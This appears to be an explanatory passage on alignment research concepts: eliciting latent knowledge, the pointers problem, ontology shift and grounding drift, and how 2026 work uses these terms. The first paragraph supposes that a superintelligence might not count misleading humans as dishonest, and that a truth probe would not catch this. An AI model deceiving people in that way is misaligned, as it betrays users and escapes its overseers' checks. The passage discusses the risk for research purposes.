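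Readers suggested harder cases. One doubted that "chair" was natural, because what stools, rocking chairs and airplane seats have in common is that one person can sit on them. Another suggested honesty, noting that people who set poisoned traps for ants deceive them, but few would call this dishonest, perhaps because people don't communicate with ants. The reader worried that honesty might make sense only between agents at a similar level, in which case a superintelligence might not apply it to humans. A truth probe would not detect this problem, because the AI could know which statements were true and still not regard misleading people as dishonest.

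### The old terms in 2026

Researchers still use the older terms, though mostly in narrower senses. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes its problem in terms of the direct translator and the human simulator, then tries to train a model to behave as it would under a better evaluator than any it has encountered. *A Test Suite for Concepts* cites the pointers problem to support the point that some things people value may not exist.

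The broadest use is in *The Open Problems of the AI Alignment Field and their Cruxes* (2026), a LessWrong post that sorts research projects by the problem they address. It puts ELK and the pointers problem under value learning, and treats ELK as covering one part of it. It lists "ontology shift" under a separate heading, about whether an AI's successor can be trusted, along with de Blanc's question of whether a goal survives when the world-model is rebuilt.

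The author found little evidence under the heading that includes ontology shift, and little on whom an AI's values should apply to once its way of representing them changes. The author notes that these gaps might reflect neglect, mismatched terminology or mistakes in the table. A reader found some of the accompanying formal proofs trivial, and the author accepted several of the criticisms and later revised the table.

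Another of its headings, *grounding drift*, covers the requirement that concepts people have checked in an AI should not change unnoticed. If something relevant to human values changes, the concept should change with it, or the AI should become less certain. To test this, researchers would have to attach a goal to a concept inside a network, let the network learn something that alters the concept, and see what it then pursues. The probe experiments do none of these steps, because they read concepts from a network without changing its goals.
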